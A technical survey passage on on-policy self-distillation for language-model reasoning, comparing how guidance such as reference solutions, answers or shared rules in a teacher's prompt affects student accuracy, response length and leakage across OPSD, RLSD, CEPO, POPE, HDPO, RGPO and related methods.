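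The decline appeared mainly when the token limit was high. With a test limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they matched their old scores or fell below them, and they wrote noticeably less. The teacher also wrote briefly when it could see the solution, but it stayed accurate because it could follow what it saw. The student learned to write as briefly without having a solution to follow. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage.

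Kaur and colleagues traced the change to forks, their term for positions where the teacher gives every token a probability below 0.25. When the teacher was given the full solution, the median share of forks in Qwen3-4B's thinking attempts fell from about 8.3% to 3.5%. In a similar model without long reasoning, it stayed near 6%. A larger teacher favored words such as "wait" where the student began to correct itself, but disfavored them when given the solution. The trained students used fewer such words, even relative to the length of their texts.

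Kim and colleagues saw a larger drop with SDPO, a close relative of OPSD. After training on mathematics with the full solution in the teacher's prompt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. GRPO raised the same model's scores from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC 2023. Replacing the full solution with its short final write-up reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

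In chemistry, by contrast, SDPO shortened the responses and raised accuracy quickly. Kim and colleagues suggest that the range of tasks explains the difference, because a model can safely compress its reasoning on similar problems but needs to express uncertainty and try again on varied ones.

### Appeals to a solution nobody supplied

Besides becoming briefer, some students learn to cite a reference solution that isn't in their prompt. One model that Yang and colleagues trained with OPSD wrote "Given that the reference solution uses 9 values" without having been given one. Later in the same response, it treated its result as contradicting this missing reference and began to recheck its work. Such mentions became steadily more common over 100 training steps.

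*Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) shows the same behaviour and links it to a growing distance between teacher and student. Longer attempts depart further from the reference solution, but the teacher still steers towards it. In the last 40% of the text of attempts longer than 1,024 tokens, the teacher put much more of its probability on tokens that were implausible under the student model.

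The guided teacher was also less reliable on long solutions. Given the full solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 90% of problems within four attempts when the solution had fewer than 128 tokens, but only 9% when it had 768 to 1,024. Longer solutions usually belong to harder problems, so length may not be the only cause.

Zhang's remedy shows one teacher the first half of the solution and another the whole of it. The student's target is

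$$\log q_\lambda = \log q_{\text{half}} + \lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}} - \log q_{\text{half}}) - C,$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A value of $\lambda$ below 1 uses only part of what the second half of the solution adds. This reduced shortcuts that depend on unseen information by 21.7% and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points compared with training on the full solution. Most of the shortcuts remained.

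The prompt may be one source of these phrases. Zhao and colleagues' teacher prompt contains the words "reference solution" for every problem, which may lead the teacher to mention one whatever the solution says. Averaging over all possible solutions wouldn't remove that tendency, so even a student that learned the averaged teacher perfectly would sometimes cite a solution it had never seen.

### Why early gains turn into leakage

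In Yang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then declined. The divergence between teacher and student fell briefly, then stayed close to its starting level. They attribute this to the information floor described earlier. When the teacher was a larger model without guidance, the divergence kept falling.

They explain the decline in accuracy by splitting each update in two. Let $q_r$ be the teacher's distribution when it sees solution $r$, $\bar q$ its average over the possible solutions, and $p$ the student's distribution. The push on the logits is

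$$q_r - p = (\bar q - p) + (q_r - \bar q).$$

The term $\bar q - p$ moves the student towards the averaged teacher and is the same for every solution $r$. The term $q_r - \bar q$ depends on $r$ and averages to zero.

In the earlier example, the teacher writes a token with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, which averages to 0.5. Suppose the student starts at 0.1. The shared part of the push is +0.4 for every problem, and the specific part is +0.4 under A and −0.4 under B. Once the student reaches 0.5, the shared part is zero, but each problem still pushes the token's probability up or down by 0.4. These pushes cancel on average, but because each is tied to a particular problem, the student can respond by memorising which solution goes with which problem. That doesn't help it solve new problems.

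According to Yang and colleagues, the shared part produces the early gains and the specific part produces the later leakage. Their argument shows how a decline could start, but not that it must, because ordinary SFT also pushes fully towards one token in each example, even when the student has already learned the right average, and this doesn't always make a model worse. The argument also can't account for every reference to a missing solution, since some could come from the averaged teacher. In their own method, the reward determines the direction of each update and the guided teacher sets only its size.

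### Does the guidance add anything?

An improvement after OPSD may come from something other than the guidance. Models such as Qwen3 have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a direct mode, in which they skip that reasoning. In the original version of OPSD, the teacher used the thinking mode and the student used the direct mode, so the two would have differed even if the teacher had not seen a solution.

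Four audits from late 2026 tried to separate these influences: *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026), *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026), and *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026).

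| Audit | Teacher's mode | Student's mode in training | What replaced the problem's own solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Thinking | Direct, then thinking | Nothing, or material from another problem |
| Li and colleagues | Same as the student's in the main tests | The model's usual mode | The answer alone, or another solved problem |
| Qiu and Agarwal | Both modes | Both modes | Nothing |
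| He and colleagues | Direct | Direct | Another problem's solution, or an answer |

**A thinking teacher with no solution.** Zhang and colleagues collected 5,319 problems and paired each with six kinds of guidance, which all contained the same answer and ranged from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace of about 4,900 tokens. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on direct attempts and tested it in thinking mode. The table gives the change in percentage points for four kinds of guidance and two controls. The competition figures come from earlier in training than the others.

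| What the teacher saw | Problems like those in training | Three competitions |
|---|---|---|
| The problem only | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| The correct answer | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| A short summary of the method | +2.2 | +4.4 |
| A polished solution | +3.1 | +4.9 |
| The complete reasoning trace | +2.4 | +2.3 |

Much of the improvement came without guidance. The polished solution added 1.3 points on the first set of problems, but this gain was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six kinds of guidance. In another model, SmolLM3-3B, the complete trace added 2.0 points halfway through training. By the end, all the SmolLM3 students scored below the untrained model, though the one trained with the trace lost the least.

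Qiu and Agarwal found that students could do better when the teacher did not see the solution. They had a teacher in thinking mode score attempts that the student wrote in direct mode, and then tested the students in direct mode. For Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, students whose teacher saw only the problem scored 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points higher than those whose teacher also saw the solution. The difference for the smallest model was within the uncertainty. Qiu and Agarwal use the term "reasoning arbitrage" for the student's gain from a mode of reasoning that the same model already has.

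**Teacher and student in the same mode.** When the modes match, the teacher and student start out differing only in the guidance in the teacher's prompt, so without guidance the student learns nothing. With matched modes, Li and colleagues found that average accuracy for three Qwen3 models fell from 53.5% to 50.7%, whereas pairing a thinking teacher with direct attempts had raised it to 56.2%. Zhang and colleagues also saw gains turn into losses when they replaced short direct attempts with long thinking ones, using the same problems and guidance.

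This agrees with Kaur and colleagues' results, but the audits cast doubt on part of their explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that the guided teacher also discouraged words such as "wait" in direct attempts, where accuracy improved. When they removed or reduced the loss at those words in further runs on direct attempts, the students used them about as often as before and did no better. So the fact that a teacher discourages these words is not enough to distinguish a helpful run from a harmful one.

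Li and colleagues also tested whether OPSD's low compute use makes up for its risks. On mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B, 50 steps of OPSD took 0.66 GPU-hours and raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours and reached 37.1%. Both methods lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy, from 64.1% to 60.8% with OPSD and to 63.4% with GRPO.

*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) reports that OPSD still works when the teacher sees a different problem and its solution. Li and colleagues compared these unrelated examples with the actual answer and the actual solution to the student's problem, using matched modes and five models. The table shows the average change in accuracy for two limits on the length of the student's training attempts.

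| What the teacher saw | Up to 256 tokens | Up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
| An unrelated problem and its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| The correct answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

An unrelated solution did less harm than the correct answer at both attempt lengths, and with longer attempts it did as well as the real solution. On problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3-1.7B reached 39.9% when the teacher saw the correct answer and 42.2% when it saw a wrong answer, made by altering the correct one with a fixed rule. These differences are small and come from single training runs, but they give no sign that the student was learning the answer's content.

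Kaur and colleagues found the reverse order for the real guidance, where the answer alone did less harm than the full solution. They used a different divergence and longer training attempts. They also tested only thinking models, whereas Li and colleagues' average includes two models without long reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues disagree more directly about unrelated material. When they replaced a problem's own solution or list of key steps with one of the same length from another problem, accuracy was about 2 points lower. So the content mattered in their setting, though each comparison rests on one training run.

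Qiu and Agarwal ruled out the possibility that the teacher was ignoring its guidance, which would have made these results unsurprising. On problems that Qwen3-8B had failed 12 times, the teacher solved none when given only the problem and 58.6% when also given the solution. When it had to continue an attempt that already contained a mistake, the solution raised its success rate from 63.0% to 88.5%.

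But the teacher was poor at finding the student's mistakes. Even when given the solution, it flagged only 13% to 26% of the partial attempts that contained an error, across the three model sizes. The gap between its probabilities and the student's was also not consistently larger on wrong attempts than on right ones. A guided teacher can thus reach the right answer by following the solution without identifying the student's error. OPSD has the teacher score attempts that contain the student's plausible errors, but the scores do not reliably single out those errors.

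He et al. argue that the guided teacher mainly controls how long a student thinks. They ran both teacher and student in direct mode and first used the plain forward KL loss. The students moved towards the teacher, but they wrote less and became less accurate. Qwen3-1.7B's responses shrank from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%.

They then capped each vocabulary item's contribution to the loss, as Zhao and colleagues had done, but set the cap very low, at $10^{-7}$. The students now moved away from the teacher. Qwen3-8B's responses more than doubled in length, and its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 49.6%.

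A cap can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the student gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "wait" 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Each token adds $p_T \log(p_T/p_S)$ to the loss, which is 0.226 for "so" and −0.110 for "wait". A cap below 0.226 replaces the first term with a constant, so only the second term still depends on the student, and it falls as "wait" becomes more likely. Training therefore raises the probability of "wait", although the teacher considers it less likely than the student does.

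The other three audits set the cap at 0.05. At that level the reversal still occurs in this example, but small disagreements pull the student towards the teacher as intended. The same nominal loss can push the student in opposite directions at different tokens, which may explain some of the conflicting results. It cannot explain all of them, because Qiu and Agarwal still saw a decline without any cap.

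To test the idea, He and colleagues trained students to move away from the teacher. The target was proportional to $p_S^{\,1+n}/p_T^{\,n}$, where a larger $n$ moves it further from the teacher. In the example above, $n = 1$ raises the target for "wait" from 0.30 to 0.62. The table shows the students' best accuracy on AIME 2024, alongside Kaur and colleagues' figures for the same models without this training, in thinking mode.

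| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mode, before training | 14.4% | 23.1% | 27.1% |
| Direct mode, OPSD with the low cap | 18.3% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Direct mode, moving away from the teacher | 41.0% | 67.1% | 73.8% |
| Thinking mode, before training | 50.2% | 72.7% | 75.8% |

The gains are large, but no student outperformed its model's existing thinking mode, which supports the view that training activated reasoning abilities the models already had. Solutions to unrelated problems worked almost as well, with best scores of 40.0%, 60.4% and 71.5%. However, the effect was hard to stop. With $n = 1$, every response reached the 32,000-token limit by step 60 and accuracy fell to zero. The best scores come from single training runs, and their checkpoints were chosen on AIME 2024, the same benchmark used to report the scores.

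Longer thinking alone did not improve accuracy much. In one variant, the teacher saw the answer the student's attempt had reached. Moving the student away from this teacher also made responses much longer, but Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. He and colleagues found that showing the teacher solutions had mainly affected words such as "wait" and "check", while showing it the student's answers mainly affected when the model stopped writing.

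Their conclusion that guidance supplies no knowledge goes further than the other audits support. Qiu and Agarwal tested a variant called Purified OPSD, which discounts what the teacher would predict from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model. With teacher and student both in thinking mode, Purified OPSD scored 0.7 to 1.9 points above the untrained models, while standard OPSD scored 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. A teacher without guidance would have changed nothing in this setting, so the solution in the teacher's prompt must have contributed. The comparison does not show whether an unrelated solution would have done the same.

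## Using guidance to find or weight solutions instead of copying them

In OPSD, the student has to match the guided teacher's probabilities, so anything the teacher draws from the guidance becomes part of the target. In reinforcement learning, the direction of each update can instead come from a checker that tests whether an attempt reached the right answer. Guidance then has a smaller role. It can help the model find a correct solution it would otherwise miss, or set how strongly training reinforces each token the student wrote.

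### When every attempt fails

GRPO samples $G$ attempts at a problem and gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It then computes each attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it if the advantage is negative. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the problem contributes nothing to training.

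*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration* reports that Qwen3-4B found no right answer in 32 attempts for more than half the problems in DAPO-Math-17K, a common training set. Training on the remaining problems can make this worse. In a typical run, the share of problems the model failed in all 16 attempts first fell and then rose again. After 150 steps, the model failed some problems it could solve before training. The proposed explanation is that updates from easy problems make the model's attempts less varied on hard ones too.

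### Starting from part of a solution

The same work, which reappeared as *POPE* (2026), proposes privileged on-policy exploration (POPE) as a remedy. Developers put the opening of a written solution to each hard problem in the prompt, with an instruction to continue from there. They then run reinforcement learning on a mixture of these guided prompts and the original ones. For the counting problem, the opening could end with the observation that the sum counts some numbers twice, leaving the model to find the multiples of 12.

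The opening should be just long enough for at least one of many attempts to succeed. If it makes the problem much easier, the skill doesn't transfer to the original prompt.

The student has guidance in its prompt during training but not later, so the transfer needs an explanation. POPE points out that a reasoning model restates the supplied facts in its own text before continuing. Training therefore strengthens continuations of text the model wrote itself, and the model can use them whenever it reaches a similar point without guidance. POPE never trains the model to produce guided text from an unguided prompt.

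The researchers compared POPE with ordinary reinforcement learning on training problems that the untrained model could solve with an opening. The POPE model solved more of these problems when tested without the opening. Fine-tuning on the written solutions made the model's attempts less varied without meaningfully improving its success rate.

### Guided attempts only after failure

Ding (2026), in *HDPO*, uses guidance only on problems where all 16 unguided attempts fail. The model then tries again with the known solution in its prompt, and a checker keeps the correct attempts. The student learns from these under the original prompt, with the loss

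$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JSD}}.$$

The second term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the guided and unguided predictions, averaged over tokens. This divergence compares both predictions with their average and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Under SFT, a token to which the student gives a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 nats to the loss. HDPO therefore pulls the student less strongly towards tokens it would hardly ever write, but it still trains the student on text written with access to the solution.

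Ding's theory doesn't remove this problem, because it justifies keeping only correct attempts when they come from the unguided prompt, and HDPO samples them from the guided one. A further bound limits the distance between the guided and unguided predictions, but Ding notes that it may be loose.

The results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct show a trade-off. The teacher here is the current model with the solution in its prompt.

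| Problems solved in at least one attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.2% | 77.5% | 82.3% |
| HDPO, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 65.1% | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| HDPO, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 62.9% | 78.6% | 83.6% |

These are the best scores from any point in training. Ding describes the gains at the lower setting as modest compared with the variation between runs. At the higher setting, the gain in the eight-attempt score also appeared on different hardware, but it came with a loss of about two points in the single-attempt score.

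### Revealing more of the solution after each failure

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of help for each problem. It divides a reference solution into $N$ parts and trains for $N+1$ epochs, or passes through the training problems. The first epoch uses no hints. After each epoch, a problem's hint grows by one part if every unguided attempt failed and shrinks by one part if any succeeded.

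In RGPO, the model first makes unguided attempts, and GRPO trains on those. If the problem has a hint, the model then writes revised solutions with the hint, an earlier attempt and that attempt's score in the prompt. RGPO keeps a revision only if it earns a higher reward than every unguided attempt. It then adds a small SFT loss on that revision under the original prompt.

Let $p$ be the chance that an unguided attempt succeeds and $s$ the chance that a guided one does. With $K$ unguided and $K_g$ guided attempts, the chance of at least one success is

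$$1-(1-p)^K(1-s)^{K_g}.$$

If an unguided attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$ and a guided attempt with probability $s = 0.3$, four attempts of each kind find at least one correct solution 76% of the time, compared with 0.8% for eight unguided attempts.

Phan, Hegde and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation. Each artificial problem requires a short series of decisions and then an answer. The untrained model usually gets the easy decisions right but has no preference for the correct choice in the hard ones. Hard problems contain four hard decisions, drawn from eight types that recur across problems. The reference solutions are always wrong about three of those types, and a full solution also reveals the final answer. They ran all the tests without hints.

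| Training | Accuracy on new hard problems |
|---|---|
| GRPO without guidance | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the full solution always in view | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning plus imitation of the reference solutions | 12.8% |
| RGPO | 99.5% |

Ordinary GRPO reached 99.1% on easy problems but almost never produced a correct solution to hard ones. When the full solution was visible during training, the model learned to copy the answer, so its accuracy fell to chance without it. Imitating the reference solutions taught the model their errors. If problems draw decision types independently, a perfect imitator would get all four hard decisions right only $(5/8)^4$, or 15%, of the time. RGPO without its reward test did about as badly as imitation.

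RGPO accepted only 7.4 guided solutions per run on average. So few were enough because the same hard decisions recur, though they may recur less in real problems. But the failure with full hints also appeared in a real vision-language model. Its training reward rose quickly while it answered in a few tokens, but it did poorly on validation problems without hints.

RGPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 16.1% to 26.8%, while GRPO raised it to 19.7%. On three tests outside mathematics, RGPO raised the model's score from 28.3% to 32.2%, while GRPO left it unchanged.

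Accepted revisions still carry some risk of a train-inference gap, because the student learns to imitate them without seeing the hint. In one published example the risk looks small. The model had counted 110 ways to settle some planets, partly because it included choosing eight planets from six. The hint was only a question about how to use the number of units each kind of planet needs, and the revision reached 100 by a derivation the student could have written alone. But the experiment ran for three epochs, and under the stated schedule the model would see half the solution in the second epoch and, if its unguided attempts kept failing, all of it in the third, so the most heavily guided text would come from the hardest problems.

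### Using guidance to set the size of an update

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whether the token is a decisive step or a filler word. Yang and colleagues use a guided model to vary the amount. In their method, RLSD, the student writes an attempt without help, and the checker determines its advantage $A$. The same model then reads the attempt with the correct answer in its prompt. If $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the unguided and guided probabilities of the token $y_t$ that the student wrote, then

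$$\Delta_t = \log P_T(y_t) - \log P_S(y_t), \qquad w_t = e^{\mathrm{sign}(A)\,\Delta_t},$$

$$\hat A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big].$$

Training treats $\hat A_t$ as a fixed number. The clip function keeps the weight within $\epsilon$ of 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much of the weighting applies. The next table uses the starting values in the experiments, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, with invented probabilities for three tokens.

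| Token | $P_S$ | $P_T$ | $P_T/P_S$ | $\hat A_t$ in a right attempt ($A=1$) | $\hat A_t$ in a wrong attempt ($A=-1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "are" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| "12" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.80 | +1.10 | −0.90 |
| "maybe" | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.33 | +0.90 | −1.10 |

When "12" appears in a correct attempt, clipping reduces its ratio from 1.8 to 1.2, and $\lambda$ then halves the distance from 1, giving a weight of 1.1. In a wrong attempt, perhaps one that finds the multiples of 12 but miscounts them, the ratio is inverted, so the token is penalized less. Because the weight is always positive, each sign in the table depends only on whether the attempt is correct.

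### What a weight can still teach

Yang and colleagues conclude from this property that guidance cannot influence the direction of training, and they present the absence of leakage as a theorem. The argument holds for the sign of one token's update in one attempt, but a model learns from the sum of many updates. Suppose "maybe" and "12" each appear equally often in right and wrong attempts. Under GRPO, each token's updates cancel. Under RLSD, the updates for "maybe" add up to 0.90 − 1.10 = −0.20 and those for "12" add up to +0.20, so the guidance alone determines the direction in both cases.

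The same effect follows from the formula. When $\Delta_t$ is small, $w_t$ is approximately $1 + \mathrm{sign}(A)\Delta_t$, which gives

$$\hat A_t \approx A + \lambda\,|A|\,\Delta_t.$$

The second term has the same sign in right and wrong attempts. Yang and colleagues show that $\Delta_t$ is the student's advantage when it learns to match the guided teacher under the reverse KL divergence. RLSD therefore contains a weaker version of the token matching it was meant to replace. One of their experiments shows that weights can leak information from the guidance. They restricted OPSD's target to the student's most likely token, so guidance affected only the weight on that token. References to a missing solution still increased during training, though more slowly than in the other versions of OPSD.

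RLSD should leak much less than that. Its weights stay between 0.9 and 1.1 at first, and $\lambda$ falls to zero over the first 50 of 200 steps, after which training is plain GRPO. A phrase the student never writes gets no reinforcement, however probable it is under the guided model. The student's uncertainty also fell less than under GRPO, which suggests the weights did not suppress doubt severely.

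The reported gain is surprisingly large for such small weights. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct averaged 56.18% on five visual reasoning tests after RLSD, compared with 53.86% after GRPO. A control with random weights of the same size would show how much of the gain depends on the guidance. *Using Experience Twice* (2026), which adds a guided term directly to the advantage, notes that the gap between the two probabilities does not establish whether a token is correct.

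Weights also cannot help with the hardest problems. *CAST* (2026) points out that RLSD depends on GRPO's advantage, which provides little signal when the attempts are all right or all wrong.

### Comparing a right answer with a wrong one

Heakl, Shaker and colleagues (2026), in *CEPO*, retested RLSD on smaller models and proposed a change to the weight. They replace the student's own probability $P_S$ with $P_T^-$, the probability the same model gives a token when its prompt contains a wrong answer from a failed attempt:

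$$w_t = \left(\frac{P_T^+(y_t)}{P_T^-(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}.$$

Here $P_T^+$ is a token's probability when the prompt contains the right answer. Suppose that seeing any answer, right or wrong, lowers the probability of "maybe" from 0.30 to 0.10. RLSD gives the token a ratio of 0.33, but CEPO gives it a ratio of 1, so the bias against hesitation disappears. If seeing a wrong answer lowers the probability of "12" to 0.30, its ratio rises from 1.8 under RLSD to 3 under CEPO.

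| Average accuracy | 8B model, Yang and colleagues | 2B model, Heakl and colleagues | 4B model, Heakl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.49% | 39.73% | 58.36% |
| GRPO | 53.86% | 41.17% | 57.43% |
| OPSD | 52.49% | 34.96% | 56.23% |
| RLSD | 56.18% | 40.05% | 58.51% |
| CEPO | not tested | 43.43% | 60.56% |

The two groups used different training data and partly different tests. RLSD's advantage over GRPO did not clearly carry over to the smaller models. RLSD scored 1.1 points lower than GRPO on one and 1.1 points higher on the other, with an uncertainty of about 0.8 points on each score.

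Heakl and colleagues also found that, in one geometry solution, RLSD spread credit across fluent introductory text, while CEPO concentrated it on the algebra that decided the answer. Yang and colleagues had shown cases in which RLSD gave more credit to the decisive steps, so a few examples are not enough to judge how well it does this.

CEPO's lead comes partly from its settings. It used a learning rate five times that of the other methods and updated its guided model at every step, whereas RLSD kept its guided model fixed for the whole 50-step run. When CEPO used a fixed guided model, its score on the 2B model fell from 43.43% to 42.18%. Heakl and colleagues accept the claim that these weights leak nothing. They measured accuracy and where credit was placed but didn't measure how often a trained model relies on missing information, so leakage remains an open question.

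### Weighting solutions that already exist

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning*, apply guided weights to ordinary SFT. A frozen copy of the initial model reads each training solution with the correct answer $c$ in its prompt. Its probability for each token becomes that token's weight in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t q_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad q_t = p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}).$$

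The three tokens in the earlier example would get weights of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10, so training would largely ignore "maybe". For a given context and answer, the loss is lowest when

$$p(v) \propto p_{\text{data}}(v)\,q(v).$$

The guidance is therefore part of what the student learns. If the training solutions continue with "12" and "both" equally often but the guided copy gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the student learns to prefer "12" by 18 to 1.

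Guided weighting could be harmful if the solutions depend on the answer. After "this sum counts" in the hinted solution, the frozen copy might give "8" a probability of 0.10 without the answer and 0.95 with it. The method would then train almost ten times as hard on a number the student cannot derive. It is safer with solutions that derive every step.

An earlier method, PriFT, uses the same weights without giving the frozen copy the answer, so it is a good control for the value of guidance. The mathematics scores are averages over five tests, and the code scores are averages over four.

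| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.72% | 42.69% | 52.08% |
| SFT | 33.86% | 36.41% | 49.03% |
| PriFT, unguided weights | 38.68% | 48.63% | 57.95% |
| Guided weights | 42.73% | 47.80% | 59.70% |

Guidance raised the score by 4.1 points for the first model and 1.8 for the code model, but lowered it by 0.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base. A variant that trains only on tokens with above-average weights reached 49.74% on that model. In all three models, more than half of the improvement over SFT came from weighting without guidance.

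For code, the guidance was a short description of the algorithm, data structures and boundary conditions. When Hu and colleagues showed the frozen copy the full reference program instead, accuracy was 57.70%, slightly below PriFT's.

### Sampling costs and checkable answers

Generating an attempt takes much longer than scoring one, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can score a finished text in a single pass. Methods that search for solutions are therefore slower than methods that only weight them.

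| Method | Guidance | Extra computation | Must check attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Opening of a solution | Attempts at guided versions of hard problems | Yes |
| HDPO | Known solution | Guided attempts at problems that all 16 unguided attempts fail | Yes |
| RGPO | Solution revealed in parts | Guided attempts (four of the eight per problem for Qwen2.5-3B) | Yes |
| RLSD | Final answer | One more reading of each attempt | Yes |
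| CEPO | Right answer and a wrong one | Two more readings of each attempt | Yes |
| Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning | Answer or description of a program | One reading of each training solution | No |

In Heakl and colleagues' experiments, 50 training steps took 5 hours 58 minutes with GRPO, 6 hours 15 minutes with RLSD and 6 hours 34 minutes with CEPO.

The first five methods need problems with answers that a program can check, such as numbers or code with tests. Their correctness filter can also accept bad reasoning that ends in a correct answer. This matters most in HDPO and the later stages of RGPO, where the writer may see the answer. Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning needs no checker during training, but it needs existing solutions and reliable guidance for the weights. Hu and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and code, and left tasks with noisy, partial or subjective outcomes to future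 work.

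## Which kinds of guidance can be removed safely

A student model can sometimes recover guidance after developers delete it. Its weights can store a rule that applies to every problem, but not the answers to problems it has never seen.

### Shared and instance-specific guidance

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a piece of text were in its prompt when the text is absent. *Instruct, Not Answer* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to work from 2021 and 2022. In the older form, the guided teacher writes the training text, while in the on-policy form, the student writes it and the teacher scores it, as in OPSD. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used the on-policy form to store system prompts, which are the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation, and general lessons that a model had drawn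 from its own past solutions.

Shared guidance, such as a system prompt, is the same for every example. The student then has only one guided teacher to match, so the information floor is zero. Instance-specific guidance, such as an answer, creates a different teacher for each problem. Under forward KL, the best compromise is the averaged teacher described earlier. Many on-policy methods use reverse KL, which swaps the two distributions, and the best student is then a geometric mean:

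$$p(v) \propto \prod_z q_z(v)^{P(z)},$$

where $q_z(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$ when it sees guidance $z$. Suppose the student cannot tell whether 12 or 24 is the right number to write next, and each is right half the time.

| Next token | Teacher, when 12 is right | Teacher, when 24 is right | Best student, forward KL | Best student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
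| "24" | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.455 | 0.34 |
| "maybe" | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Under reverse KL, the student writes "maybe" more than three times as often as either teacher would, because neither teacher nearly rules it out.

In *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of compromise explains when OPSD works. In their experiments, OPSD failed on mathematics, where each problem came with its own guidance, but it stored a fixed system prompt with no loss of accuracy. On CharacterBench and EmotionBench, which they used to test conversational style, it learned faster than the reinforcement learning methods GRPO and PPO did from the same number of samples.

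Adopting a style may be easier than solving competition problems, so comparing these tasks doesn't show how much of the failure came from the answers. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* also describes failures that occur without hidden guidance. A Qwen3-14B teacher scored 62.1% on GPQA-Diamond when it continued its own reasoning, but 46.0% when it continued a student's. In another run, the loss covered only 20 candidate tokens at each position, which left an error in the gradient. The student improved at first, but by step 1,000 it was writing little except "maybe".

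### Rules and answers on the same task

Yu, Han and colleagues compared the two kinds of guidance on one task. The student translates English statements into first-order logic, and a solver determines whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. The instance-specific guidance was the correct translation of each problem. The shared guidance was one of five short rules, the same for every problem. One rule required the teacher to write an explicit "for all" symbol in every general statement. Another required it to use one fixed name per concept, because the solver treats "like" and "likes" as unrelated.

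The researchers trained on 1,200 problems from one logic dataset and tested on 300 from the same dataset or another. Their score is the chance that four attempts at a problem are all correct. The next table shows results with Olmo3-32B as the teacher and Olmo3-7B as the student, given as changes in points from the same distillation without guidance. The researchers had picked the rule for each dataset in earlier experiments with Qwen3 models.

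| Trained on | What the teacher saw | Tested on ProverQA | Tested on ProofWriter | Tested on ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProverQA | Correct translation | +0.7 | −8.7 | −12.5 |
| ProverQA | "One name per concept" | +4.7 | +7.9 | −1.3 |
| ProofWriter | Correct translation | −10.0 | +17.3 | −1.0 |
| ProofWriter | "Explicit 'for all'" | +6.4 | +18.0 | +5.9 |

The Qwen3 experiments covered 12 combinations of teacher, training dataset and unfamiliar test dataset. On average, correct translations lowered the score by 7.8 points, while the rules raised it by 0.7. The figure for the rules averages all five, including ones that suited the data badly, so it doesn't depend on picking the best rule afterwards. On the dataset used for training, correct translations helped more, adding 5.1 points compared with 1.3 for the average rule. A developer who tested only on familiar problems would therefore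 often have chosen the translations.

The students' errors suggest one reason for the harm. After training on ProverQA with correct translations, the share of attempts that used several names for one concept rose by 12.6 percentage points. The student can't see the names in the correct translation and has no reason to choose them, but a teacher reading the translation may favour them even after the student has picked others.

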